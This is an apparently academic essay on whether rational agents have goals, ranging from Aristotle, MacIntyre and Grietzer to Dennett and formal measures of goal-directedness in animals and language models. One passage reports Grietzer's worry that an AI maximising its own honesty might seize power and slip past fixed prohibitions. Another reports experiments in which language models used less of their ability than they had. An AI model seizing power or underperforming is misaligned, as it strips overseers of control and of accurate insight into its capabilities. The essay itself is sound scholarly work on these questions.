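Ruth, who bought more boards with nothing in mind to make, may be planing for its own sake. Her end would then be the planing itself, rather than a bench or anything else that remains when she stops. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, observes that many philosophers think practical rationality consists partly in coordinating means and ends. This account fits making a bench better than friendship or mathematics, where people seem to act rationally without aiming at a separate result.

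Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* by distinguishing ends that are activities from ends that are products separate from the activities that produce them. Shipbuilding aims at a ship, whereas acting well is its own end. In the *Metaphysics*, he tests whether an activity is complete by comparing tenses. Someone who is seeing a thing has already seen it, but someone who is building a house has not yet built it. If the builder stops halfway, there is no house, while a woman who looks at the street for only a minute has still looked at it.

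An activity can fail this test even if someone values it for itself. Ruth has not planed a board until it is flat, so she has something to finish with each board, even if she bought them all for the pleasure of planing. Someone who values an activity for itself may also have a further end in doing it. Aristotle held that we choose pleasure and understanding both for themselves and for the sake of happiness.

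### The child who plays chess for candy

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), imagines a clever seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child plays to win, but as long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually care about what chess itself offers, such as its particular kind of strategic imagination. If the child cheated then, she would lose what she was playing for.

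MacIntyre calls candy, money and status external goods, because people can get them in many other ways. Internal goods are available only to those who take part in the activity and try to meet its standards. *Missing the point?* (2026), a blog post on this distinction, gives his example of portrait painting, whose internal goods include excellent portraits and the painter's way of life. MacIntyre's distinction differs from Aristotle's, because a portrait is a product that remains when the painting stops. The portrait counts as an internal good because nobody can explain what makes it excellent without using the standards of portrait painting.

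A practice, in MacIntyre's sense, is a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with internal goods of this kind. Farming and football are practices, but planting turnips and kicking a ball skilfully are not. He adds that people who try to meet a practice's standards extend both their abilities and their ideas of what they are trying to achieve. Painters learn what a good portrait is partly by painting, much as Ruth learned what she wanted for her hall by working on the boards.

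Practices still have external ends. Keith Breen (2016), quoted in *On MacIntyre*, notes that fishing and farming aim at both internal and external goods. One person may take part for the internal goods while another does the same thing only for pay. *Moral education at work* argues that someone who works solely for payment is not engaging in a practice, however complex and well established the work may be.

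Two children might make the same moves in a chess game, one for candy and the other for love of chess, but only the first would cheat if the adult left the room. A causalist can say that different desires move them, as with the two diners eating asparagus. MacIntyre's distinction is about what the children want, and he can accept that their wants cause their moves.

### Acting for a value one does not yet grasp

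Unlike MacIntyre's child, who needs an adult to offer candy to get started, the people whom the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses in *Aspiration* (2018) set out on their own to acquire a value. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. Long symphonies still bore her. She has some idea that the music is worth loving, but she can't yet hear what is good about it, and she takes the class to find out.

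Callard calls such a student an aspirant, someone who expects her understanding of a value to improve as she pursues it. An ambitious person, by contrast, pursues something whose value she thinks she already understands, such as wealth. Callard says aspirants act on "proleptic" reasons, in anticipation of a value they only partly grasp. The student may also motivate herself with thoughts of her grade or of pleasing her teacher, but if those were her only reasons, she could pass the course, still find the music dull, and have no cause for regret.

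The student had a goal before she enrolled, which was to become a lover of classical music. The priority claim therefore fits her decision to take the class, and she can think about her goal well enough to choose a means to it. But she can't yet say in any detail what would satisfy it. She has to rely on the example of people who already love the music, and she may later decide that she had misunderstood what they loved. Callard's case therefore shows that an agent can rationally pursue a goal while understanding little of its value, but not that she can pursue it without representing it at all.

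### Grietzer's argument against goals

Peli Grietzer goes further than MacIntyre or Callard. In his essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), he claims that "rational people don't have goals". He thinks people act rationally when their actions fit into practices. A practice, as he defines it, is a network of actions, dispositions to act, criteria for evaluating actions, and resources for acting. In mathematics, these might be proofs, the habit of checking special cases, standards such as elegance, and a stock of known theorems. Such a network counts as a practice only if actions that score well by its criteria reliably tend to cause more such actions.

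Grietzer argues for this view with a dilemma about how good activities contribute to a good life. Friends speak openly to each other in order to become closer. If their talk is valuable only in itself, it becomes a kind of ritual, and we ignore what they hope it will do for the friendship. If it is valuable only as a means, we have to look elsewhere for the good of friendship, and it is hard to see what is left once we set aside everything friends do together. He concludes that a friend's words belong to the friendship roughly as a note belongs to a melody. Dewey had also rejected a sharp distinction between means and ends.

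One could escape the dilemma by saying, as Aristotle might, that the conversation is valuable both in itself and as a means. Grietzer thinks that adding the two values misses how they are related. People often defend research in quantum physics by pointing to the technology it has produced, without meaning that the research is worthwhile only for that reason. On his reading, they offer its usefulness as evidence that the research belongs to a larger, flourishing enterprise. This plausibly describes how people argue, though some may only be giving a sceptical audience a reason it already accepts.

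### Four proofs of one theorem

Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao's essay *What is good mathematics?* (2007). Tao lists 21 qualities that can make a piece of mathematics good, including rigour, elegance, depth, usefulness and clear exposition. Mathematicians don't agree on how to rank them. But Tao observes that work good in one of these ways tends to lead to work good in others, and he tentatively suggests that a single notion of quality may underlie them all.

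He illustrates this with the history of a theorem about arithmetic progressions, sequences with equal steps such as the prime numbers 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured in the 1930s that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, contains progressions of every length. Klaus Roth proved this for progressions of length three in 1953, and Endre Szemerédi proved it for every length in 1975.

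If mathematicians had wanted only to know whether the conjecture was true, they could have stopped there. Instead, Hillel Furstenberg looked for a completely different proof and found one using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Others later proved the theorem using hypergraphs, a generalisation of networks, and Timothy Gowers proved it using Fourier analysis. Mathematicians also found many unexpected uses for a tool Szemerédi had introduced, which approximates a very large network by a simpler one. Ben Green and Tao later drew on several of these approaches to prove that the primes contain progressions of every length, a problem that had helped motivate Erdős and Turán.

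The later proofs fit Grietzer's account because they show people continuing an activity after they had reached its most obvious goal. But these mathematicians also had ordinary goals. Roth wanted to prove a particular statement, and so did the people who spent years trying to extend his method. A defender of the standard view can cite those goals to explain what they did on any given day. The practice helps explain why they thought the statement worth proving, and why Furstenberg wanted another proof of something already known to be true.

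Tao also warns against a field in which people generalise and refine results for their own sake while the subject drifts. He thinks good mathematics depends on how a result fits into a larger story, and he says mathematicians have a sense that some piece of work is "on to something". Grietzer agrees that mathematicians should care where the subject is going, and he includes the future of the practice in his account of what it is to do mathematics well.

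### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Grietzer sums up his view in the formula "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician cares about the future of mathematics and tries to influence it by doing good mathematics. A friend who wants a friendship to last tries to be a good friend. He could also lie to make the other person dependent on him, but that would not be a friendly way to promote the friendship.

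Grietzer draws on the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's work on scientific fraud to argue that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would sometimes have reason to use fraud, bribery or slander against colleagues they thought mistaken. Such scientists resemble the child who plays only for candy, except that their goal is admirable. Grietzer thinks science works partly because scientists try to win others over by doing good research, so a colleague with a bad theory has to get it past everyone else's standards.

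The formula is practical only where doing an activity well tends to lead to more of it being done well. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition. Mathematics appears to meet it, since good theorems give other mathematicians methods and questions to work with. Playing hoaxes may not, because a good hoax makes people suspicious, which makes the next one harder to carry out.

Grietzer requires the best mathematical work to be roughly the work that does most to promote good mathematics later. He compares only mathematical actions with one another, so it doesn't matter that lobbying for funds might sometimes do more for the subject than proving a theorem. But even a trivial mathematical action could do the most good. If a billionaire promised to give 100 billion dollars to mathematical research once the mathematician Jacob Lurie had done some long division by hand, the long division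 would do more for mathematics than any proof. Grietzer accepts this example and limits his claim to normal circumstances.

Limited evidence suggests that mathematics meets the condition. Tao examines one very successful line of research in detail, and he concedes that it is hard to predict which work will lead to further work. A history of promising theorems that led nowhere might give a different impression.

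### A small sacrifice and a large one

Some people might be able to do more good mathematics, or be kinder, in the future by doing slightly worse today. Grietzer gives a decision rule for such cases, which he states for qualities such as kindness and honesty. People can show these qualities in any activity, and he regards them as practices too. The agent scores each possible action on how kind it is and on how kind her later actions are likely to be if she takes it, then chooses the action with the highest combined score. Both scores have an upper limit, and the limit is lower for later actions.

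A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let both ratings run from 0 to 1, and let the future count for 0.3 as much as the present:

score = present quality + 0.3 × expected future quality

A tired nurse at the end of her shift can stay with a frightened patient until he falls asleep. She can stay nearly as long and then go home to rest, so that she will be more patient tomorrow. Or she can leave him alone and spend the evening applying for a job that would give her far more time with patients.

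| Action | Present quality | Expected future quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay until he sleeps | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05 |
| B: stay a little less, then rest | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.85 + 0.27 = 1.12 |
| C: leave him and apply for the job | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 + 0.30 = 0.50 |

The nurse chooses B, accepting a small loss of kindness now for a large gain later. She would choose A if she cared only about the present and C if she cared only about the future. Because the future rating can't exceed 1, it adds at most 0.3 to a score, so she would never give up more than 0.3 of present quality for a better future. Without that limit, a future rating of 10 would raise C's score to 3.2, and she would choose C and leave the patient.

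Grietzer doesn't specify 0.3 or any other weight, and he suggests that a fuller rule would also count other people's future kindness. He expects the agent to lose little by following the rule, because an agent who looks for an action that is both kind and likely to promote kindness can nearly always find one. When she can't, he thinks it is just as well that she refuses the large sacrifice, since a person who would do anything for future kindness has probably misunderstood what kindness is.

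Grietzer concludes that artificial agents should reason in this way too. He worries that an AI whose goal was to maximise its own future honesty might seize power to protect it, and that a capable system would find ways round fixed prohibitions. He would rather train AIs to promote honesty honestly, and to treat openness to correction the same way. He doesn't claim this would make every such system safe, because it is hard to say, for example, whether an AI mathematician that acquires more computing power is still doing mathematics.

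### Whether doing mathematics well is a goal

One objection is that a mathematician who tries to do mathematics well has the goal of doing mathematics well. In the ordinary sense of "goal" this is correct, since a goal can be an activity. Tao himself writes of "our common goal of greater mathematical progress and understanding". *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* argues more generally that someone who wants to achieve an end honestly or tastefully has a further end, a "meta-end", concerning how she achieves it. On this analysis, someone who promotes mathematics mathematically has two goals.

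Grietzer can reply that he is denying a narrower view, on which an agent can evaluate her means and her outcomes separately and usually lets the outcomes decide. The woman in the warm room can evaluate them separately. She knows what a cool room is without knowing anything about windows, and if she also wants quiet, she can compare the window with the fan on both counts. A mathematician, by contrast, can't describe the progress she hopes for without relying on the same standards of good mathematics that she uses to judge her next step. Splitting her aim into an outcome and a way of reaching it would therefore be artificial.

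Grietzer adds that quantities such as the total excellence of philosophy make little sense outside the practice. If Aristotle's work is among the best philosophy ever written, we could ask whether it would be good to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece. He thinks any answer would be arbitrary, and that a philosopher trying to write a good paper never needs one. This seems right, but it doesn't distinguish practices from ordinary goals. The woman who wants a cool room doesn't need to know how valuable a universe full of cool rooms would be either. The argument applies to agents that try to maximise a total over whole histories of the world, but the standard view doesn't say that people do this.

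His slogan is therefore too strong. People who take part in practices do have particular goals, such as proving a conjecture, and the general goal of doing the activity well. He has better support for his more careful claim that, in some rational activities, the agent can't fully specify her goal apart from the activity and then look for the most efficient way to reach it.

### Maximising a score

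Another objection is that the nurse still maximises something. She calculates a score for each option and takes the highest, just as the woman with the window and the fan did. Grietzer admits that a utility function could describe his agents, but says it would look unnatural and use concepts that mix actions with outcomes. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so finding one that fits the nurse's behaviour tells us little about her.

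Suppose a fourth action, D, would lead to the same future as B but was as unkind as C. Its score would be 0.2 + 0.27, or 0.47, against 1.12 for B. An agent who cared only about the future would rate B and D equally. The nurse strongly prefers B, because the action itself counts in her rule. So the objection is right that she maximises a quantity, but most of that quantity comes from what she is doing, not from a result she could have reached by other means.

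### A virtue as a policy or a motive

A commenter in the online discussion *is there instrumental convergence for virtues* suspects that a virtue is only the policy, or pattern of behaviour, that some other motive produces, and not a motive itself. A programmer could imitate a loyal friend by writing separate instructions for every situation such a friend might meet, but the program would need new instructions for each new situation. A chess program that searches through possible moves needs no such list, because the values it assigns to the pieces affect its play in nearly every position. The commenter thinks that the pursuit of good consequences gives an agent a similarly general method, and he asks for an equally explicit method that would turn intelligence into virtuous action.

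The same doubt applies to people. If "she stayed because she is kind" means only that she tends to do such things, the explanation is trivial in the way Davidson's critics feared explanations by desire would be.

Someone in the discussion replies that virtue includes practical wisdom, which involves predicting the results of one's actions. The commenter accepts that a virtuous agent can make predictions, but asks how she gets from them to a choice. Grietzer's rule is a partial answer, since it is explicit and the nurse can apply it to new situations. It also shows how acting virtuously differs from optimising for virtue, another question from the discussion, because an agent who optimised for future kindness would choose C.

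The rule only works, however, if something supplies the ratings, and it includes no account of how the nurse knows that staying deserves 0.9 and leaving 0.2. For mathematics, Grietzer appeals to the trained judgment that Tao calls an "undefinable sense". For machines, he suggests that developers could train a language model to rate actions and then improve the ratings with help from human experts. Neither suggestion is the explicit method that the commenter asked for, although an agent that pursues good consequences also needs a way to judge which consequences are good.

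If the nurse does choose in this way, her judgment that staying would be kind is part of what moves her, and "kind" describes more than a pattern in her behaviour. That is compatible with the causal claim. But she is judging the action she is considering, and she can find it kind without first picturing a later result.

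## Goals as descriptions attributed by an observer

The nurse's colleagues can predict that she will stay with a frightened patient without knowing how she reaches her decisions. They assume she wants to be kind and ask what a sensible person with that aim would do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that having a goal consists in being predictable in this way. On his account, a system has a goal if treating it as a rational pursuer of that goal predicts its behaviour well, however it works inside.

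This method of prediction is the intentional stance. Gergely and colleagues at first thought that infants take this stance. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. A neighbour who takes the intentional stance can predict that the woman in the warm room will try the fan if the window sticks. To predict this from the physical stance, he would need an enormous amount of information about her brain and muscles.

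This account keeps the purpose claim, since the woman's goal still makes sense of what she does. It doesn't need the representation claim or the causal claim, because the neighbour's prediction can succeed whether or not any particular state in her represents a cooler room.

### Dots and centres of gravity

Goals of this kind may be more than convenient fictions. Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that beliefs and other mental states are real in much the same way as centres of gravity. A van may tip over on a bend because its centre of gravity is too high, but a mechanic who takes the van apart won't find the centre of gravity among the pieces. A centre of gravity is also useful, unlike Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but nobody has any reason to refer to it.

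Dennett used printed dots to explain what makes a pattern real. In his example, a picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and in each row ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black squares. Someone could send this picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett called such a list the bit map. A description of the squares, followed by a list of any dots that don't fit, is much shorter. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so a picture with ten wrong dots needs about 100 bits for the exceptions, plus a short description of the squares. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the bit map.

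Dennett concluded that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Observers with different senses or interests will notice different patterns, but they don't create them. He placed this "mild realism" between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs must be structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view, as Dennett read him, that the patterns depend entirely on the observer.

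The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an alien who can calculate every physical cause and so doesn't need to attribute beliefs and desires to anyone. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett answered that the alien would miss something real. For example, it could predict each movement of a woman's arm without noticing that opening the window and turning on the fan would have served the same goal.

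Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate, and that Dennett avoids explaining how the intentional level relates to more physical levels. The first objection is fair, because the path of a falling stone also has a short description, so finding a pattern in behaviour doesn't show that the pattern is a goal.

### Facts or projections

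In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether statements about the goals of living things report facts or whether people project goals onto nature. Biologists and philosophers have described both a tadpole's development and a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched as goal-directed. But learning how one works reveals nothing about the other. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Okasha suggests that we may group such processes together only because they remind us of someone trying to do something.

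He thinks goal-directed processes form a natural kind only if they share some internal feature, and that the best candidate is an inner representation of the end state that helps to produce the process. Outward behaviour is compatible with too many possibilities, and the goal may no longer exist, as when a salmon swims towards a stream that has dried up.

Okasha is more accepting of another habit of biologists, who explain evolved behaviour as if the animal had thought about its evolutionary interests. They may say that female rats kill malformed offspring because they don't want to waste resources on them. This captures the fact that most of an animal's traits evolved to serve a single end, its fitness, even though it isn't literally what motivates the rat. The description misleads when the traits don't all serve that end. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every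 evening and clamps itself to the tip, where it is more likely to be eaten by a sheep, which the parasite needs to enter to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treated the ant as a single agent pursuing its own survival would misunderstand the climb.

Okasha's ant example supports Dennett against the view that goals are only projections. Although the biologist chooses to describe the ant as an agent, whether that description fits doesn't depend on her choice. The example gives less support to the idea that goals explain what an animal does at a given moment, because Okasha uses "goal" here to mean an evolutionary function.

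### A utility function for anything

Dennett's account needs some limit on what can count as a goal. Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday. If the only possible outcomes are tea and coffee, no fixed preference for one over the other fits both choices. But an observer can divide the outcomes more finely, into tea on Monday, coffee on Monday, and so on. If she then assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the man chose and 0 to whatever he turned down, both choices maximise his utility.

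If a man drinks tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, an observer who has seen both choices can write a utility function that they maximise. The observer could have done the same for any other pair of choices. Even a stone maximises utility in this sense, if lying exactly where it lies is given a utility of 1. Such functions are empty because they can be written to fit any behaviour equally well, and the man's function doesn't predict what he will drink on Wednesday.

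There are 1,024 possible sequences of tea and coffee over ten days. If the man drinks tea on all ten, the hypothesis that he prefers tea has passed a test, because any of the other 1,023 sequences would have counted against it. If the observer instead treats the same drink on different days as different options, she needs a different utility function for each sequence. Picking one of the 1,024 functions takes ten bits, the same number as listing the ten choices, so her utility function is like a bit map of Dennett's dots, which records each dot separately.

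An observer has two obvious ways to exclude empty attributions. She can penalise complicated utility functions, such as one with a separate clause for each day, or restrict which outcomes they can depend on. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach and lets her leave the agent's own actions out of the utility function. She then attributes one of the remaining goals to the agent only if it predicts those actions better than chance.

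Jonathan Bennett proposed a further limit in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Under his "unity condition", talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The woman's tug at the sash and her reach for the fan meet this condition. A thermostat's behaviour arguably doesn't, because one mechanical rule covers everything it does.

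### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device hypothesis is a rule that says how the system responds to what it senses. An agent hypothesis gives the system a goal and assumes that it usually takes the best available step towards it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

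P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In the general version of the theory, each hypothesis also has a starting weight that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. This complexity penalty makes the utility function with dated drinks very unlikely from the beginning.

Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to Dennett's examples. Someone who says a thrown stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so the physical explanation is better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win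 at Go" is a short description.

They also tested the calculation on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move. Under the agent hypotheses, it had one of the balloons as a goal. In the table, a lower number means the hypothesis predicted the movements better.

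| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The numbers are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so the gap of 6.85 in the second row means that the movements were about 940 times more probable under the agent hypotheses than under the device hypotheses. The third row shows that the triangle could be inefficient and still count as an agent. When it set off towards one balloon and then went to another, the agent hypotheses did better than the device hypotheses only if they allowed for occasional changes of goal.

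These results depend on which hypotheses the researchers included. Someone might say that the triangle in the fourth row wanted to avoid walls, but that was not on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the probability subjective.

Another problem, a theoretical one, is that an observer with unlimited computing power can describe any agent as a device that contains a general planning program and a goal. The agent description can be shorter than this device description by at most the length of the planning program, which is fixed. Nozick's alien would be an observer of this kind. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising hypotheses for computing time as well as length, which makes the advantage of the agent description depend partly on the observer's limits.

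### A mouse and some cheese

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. In their simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is before turning left or right. The observer hypothesises that getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1.

A mouse can pursue cheese without being perfect at it, so the definition covers every level of competence. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, it takes the most random policy that achieves it. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The measure then uses whichever of these policies best predicts the real mouse:

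goal-directedness = the highest average value of [ln(probability the policy gave to the action) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

In this example, each policy turns towards the cheese with some probability *q*. If the real mouse does so with probability *p*, the policy's score is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*) + ln 2

The score is highest when *q* equals *p*. For a mouse that turns towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the maximum is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2, or −0.50 + 0.69, which is 0.19. It is 0.69 for a mouse that always turns towards the cheese and 0 for one that turns at random. These scores are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 0.69 nats is one bit.

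A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always missing the cheese is as unlikely by chance as always getting it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The measure avoids empty utility functions only if the observer chooses the outcomes sensibly. If the outcomes include the mouse's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. If they leave out what the mouse is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence about a goal, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't mean there is no goal.

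### Willingness and ability

A mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time may not care much about it, or may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations by asking how much of its ability a system uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

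Suppose a mouse's sense of smell is right about which side the cheese is on 80 per cent of the time, and the mouse always goes to the side it smells. A mouse choosing at random gets the cheese half the time. If we divide a mouse's improvement over chance by the largest improvement its sense of smell allows, this mouse scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5), or 1. A mouse with a perfect sense of smell that gets the cheese equally often scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. MacDermott's measure gives both mice 0.19 if the observer's model includes only the position of the cheese, but it gives the first mouse 0.69 if the model also includes what that mouse smelled.

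Everitt and colleagues applied their measure to language models available from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of a block. The researchers recorded its errors, then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always used the two blocks with the highest estimates. The simulation gave the best result that the model's abilities allowed.

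Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor arrangement anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still didn't use them fully.

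A model with a low score may still have had goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring carefully. Their score concerns only the goal in the instructions, and the observer has to specify that goal first.

### No cheese, and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their arguments use MacDermott's example of a mouse.

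Rajcic and Søgaard first consider a grid with no cheese in it. No route is then better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. They conclude that MacDermott and colleagues' definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't affect. But MacDermott and colleagues had proved that the goal-directedness score is always 0 in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. This reply is weak, since a score of 0 means that the goal predicts the agent's behaviour no better than chance.

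The example does show that the measure can be too strict. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid scores 0 for pursuing cheese, although it may want cheese as much as the man in the kitchen wants matches. MacDermott could include other grids where searching would lead to cheese, but the mouse's score would then depend on which grids the observer included. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem with two examples, a stone that can't move towards cheese and a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns.

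Next they add a second mouse. Both mice can smell the cheese and watch each other, and they choose at the same time. Each decision now depends on the other, which creates a loop that the original method can't handle. If the mice are competing and one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell. Game theorists have methods for such problems, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The methods also require the observer to make assumptions, such as whether the mice are cooperating.

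This difficulty is a serious practical limit, because most interesting agents deal with other agents. But it is weaker evidence that there is no fact about what the mice want, since many facts are hard to calculate. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest only that the difficulty might be a sign of an inadequate framework.

The best argument for treating goals as an observer's descriptions is about how finely to specify them. A mouse that approaches a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will relieve its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. An experimenter can rule out some of these possibilities, for example by swapping cheddar for cream cheese, but she can always add another detail to the goal that her experiments haven't tested.

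In MacDermott's experiments, the researchers calculated the best policies for a grid in which the goal was a region of one to four squares. When the region was larger, an agent could reach it more easily, so the true goal was less useful for predicting its behaviour. But the agent always went to the nearest squares in the region, so a narrower goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal the researchers had designed it for.

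Dennett would accept some of this, since he thought that if two attributions of goals accounted for an agent's behaviour equally well, no deeper fact would decide between them. But although an observer can choose which goal to ask about, she can't choose how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. If MacDermott's mouse turns towards the cheese with probability 0.8, anyone who measures how well the cheese predicts its turns will get 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard's title is closer to the view that Dennett attributed to Rorty than to Dennett's own.

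### Reading a task from a network's weights

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from a different distribution in each task. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify which task a network had learned from the network's raw weights, the fixed strengths of its connections.

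Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance when there were enough networks to give reliable results. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. They admitted that the failure might instead be due to the kind of probe they used.

The result probably doesn't generalise far, because a network's weights stay fixed after training, whereas its activations change with each input, and a system might represent its current goal in its activations. Rajcic and Søgaard's main target here was work by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who say they trained classifiers on activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also describes probing an agent's activations before and after it reasons.

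Raw weights are particularly hard to read. If a network has a hidden layer, swapping two of its units along with their connections rearranges the weights without changing what the network does. But the weights still determine how the network sorts every point, so a researcher could identify the task by giving it some points to sort, as long as the two tasks require different dividing lines. In that case, the weights contained the information, but not in a form that these probes could use.

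The networks were also very simple. Each one classified a point in a single pass and had nothing to pursue over time. It is debatable whether such a network has a goal, so we can infer little from the experiment about a system that has to keep track of a target while it looks for a route.

### Mice that behave alike

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In a grid where cheese is the only yellow thing, it behaves exactly like a mouse that represents cheese as food. Both mice get the same score on MacDermott's measure. A realist about goals will say that the mice still want different things, and that the difference is inside them.

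Dennett can reply that the observer hasn't seen enough behaviour. If she puts yellow wax in the grid, the mice may go different ways. The realist can pose a harder case, in which two mice would behave alike in every situation. One works out where the cheese is and chooses a route, while the other has a stored response for every grid it could ever meet. The representation claim seems true of the first mouse and false of the second, but no test of their behaviour will tell them apart. Okasha makes a similar point about animals that behave in every respect as if they had beliefs and desires.

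A defender of Dennett could answer that no real mouse could store so many responses. A grid of 100 squares has 9,900 ways to place a mouse and a piece of cheese on different squares. If there are also 20 places where a wall may or may not stand, the list has over 10 billion entries. An animal that responds well to all of them must have some way to choose that requires less storage.

That is a good reason to expect some organisation inside the mouse, but that organisation needn't include a representation of the cheese. Okasha describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which can take a long detour to reach its prey, even when it loses sight of the prey on the way. Experiments suggest that the spider follows a simple rule based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, although it seems to study the ground and plan its path. An observer who credited the spider with a plan would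 predict many of its detours correctly but be wrong about how it produces them.

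## Tests for goals represented inside animals and machines

A plan and a simple rule can produce the same detour, so to learn whether the spider *Portia* plans its route, biologists have to find out how it produces the detour. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have run experiments on how rats, mice, people and neural networks produce their behaviour.

The standard view is right about a piece of behaviour if the agent has an inner state that meets three conditions:

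- Content: the state stands for the outcome. It differs when the agent pursues something else, and it can occur when the outcome is absent.
- Timing: the state exists before the behaviour it explains.
- Influence: altering the state changes the behaviour, and the change fits what the altered state stands for.

The influence condition needs its second half because a blow to the head also changes behaviour. The heater's set point meets all three conditions if a stored number can represent a temperature, so a system can pass the test without wanting anything. But the test excludes the marble in its bowl and any attractor model in which nothing sets the target separately from the movement towards it.

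### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

A hungry rat that presses a lever may be trying to get food. Or each pellet it earned in the past may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. The food would then explain how the rat learned to press, but the rat need not represent food when it presses now. Butterfill describes the usual distinction, in which associations explain mere responses, while a purposive action normally happens only when it fulfils one of the agent's purposes.

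The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a test in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). They argued that we should explain an animal's action by its belief that the action produces a certain outcome and its desire for that outcome only if experiments show that the action depends on both. If an experimenter changes what the action leads to, or how much the animal wants the outcome, the action should change to match.

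Walking towards food does not always show that an animal is acting on a goal. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where a food cup moved away twice as fast as they approached it. If a chick walked away from the cup, the cup followed and caught up. The chicks kept chasing the cup. An animal that wanted the food and understood the effect of its movements would have learned to walk away from it.

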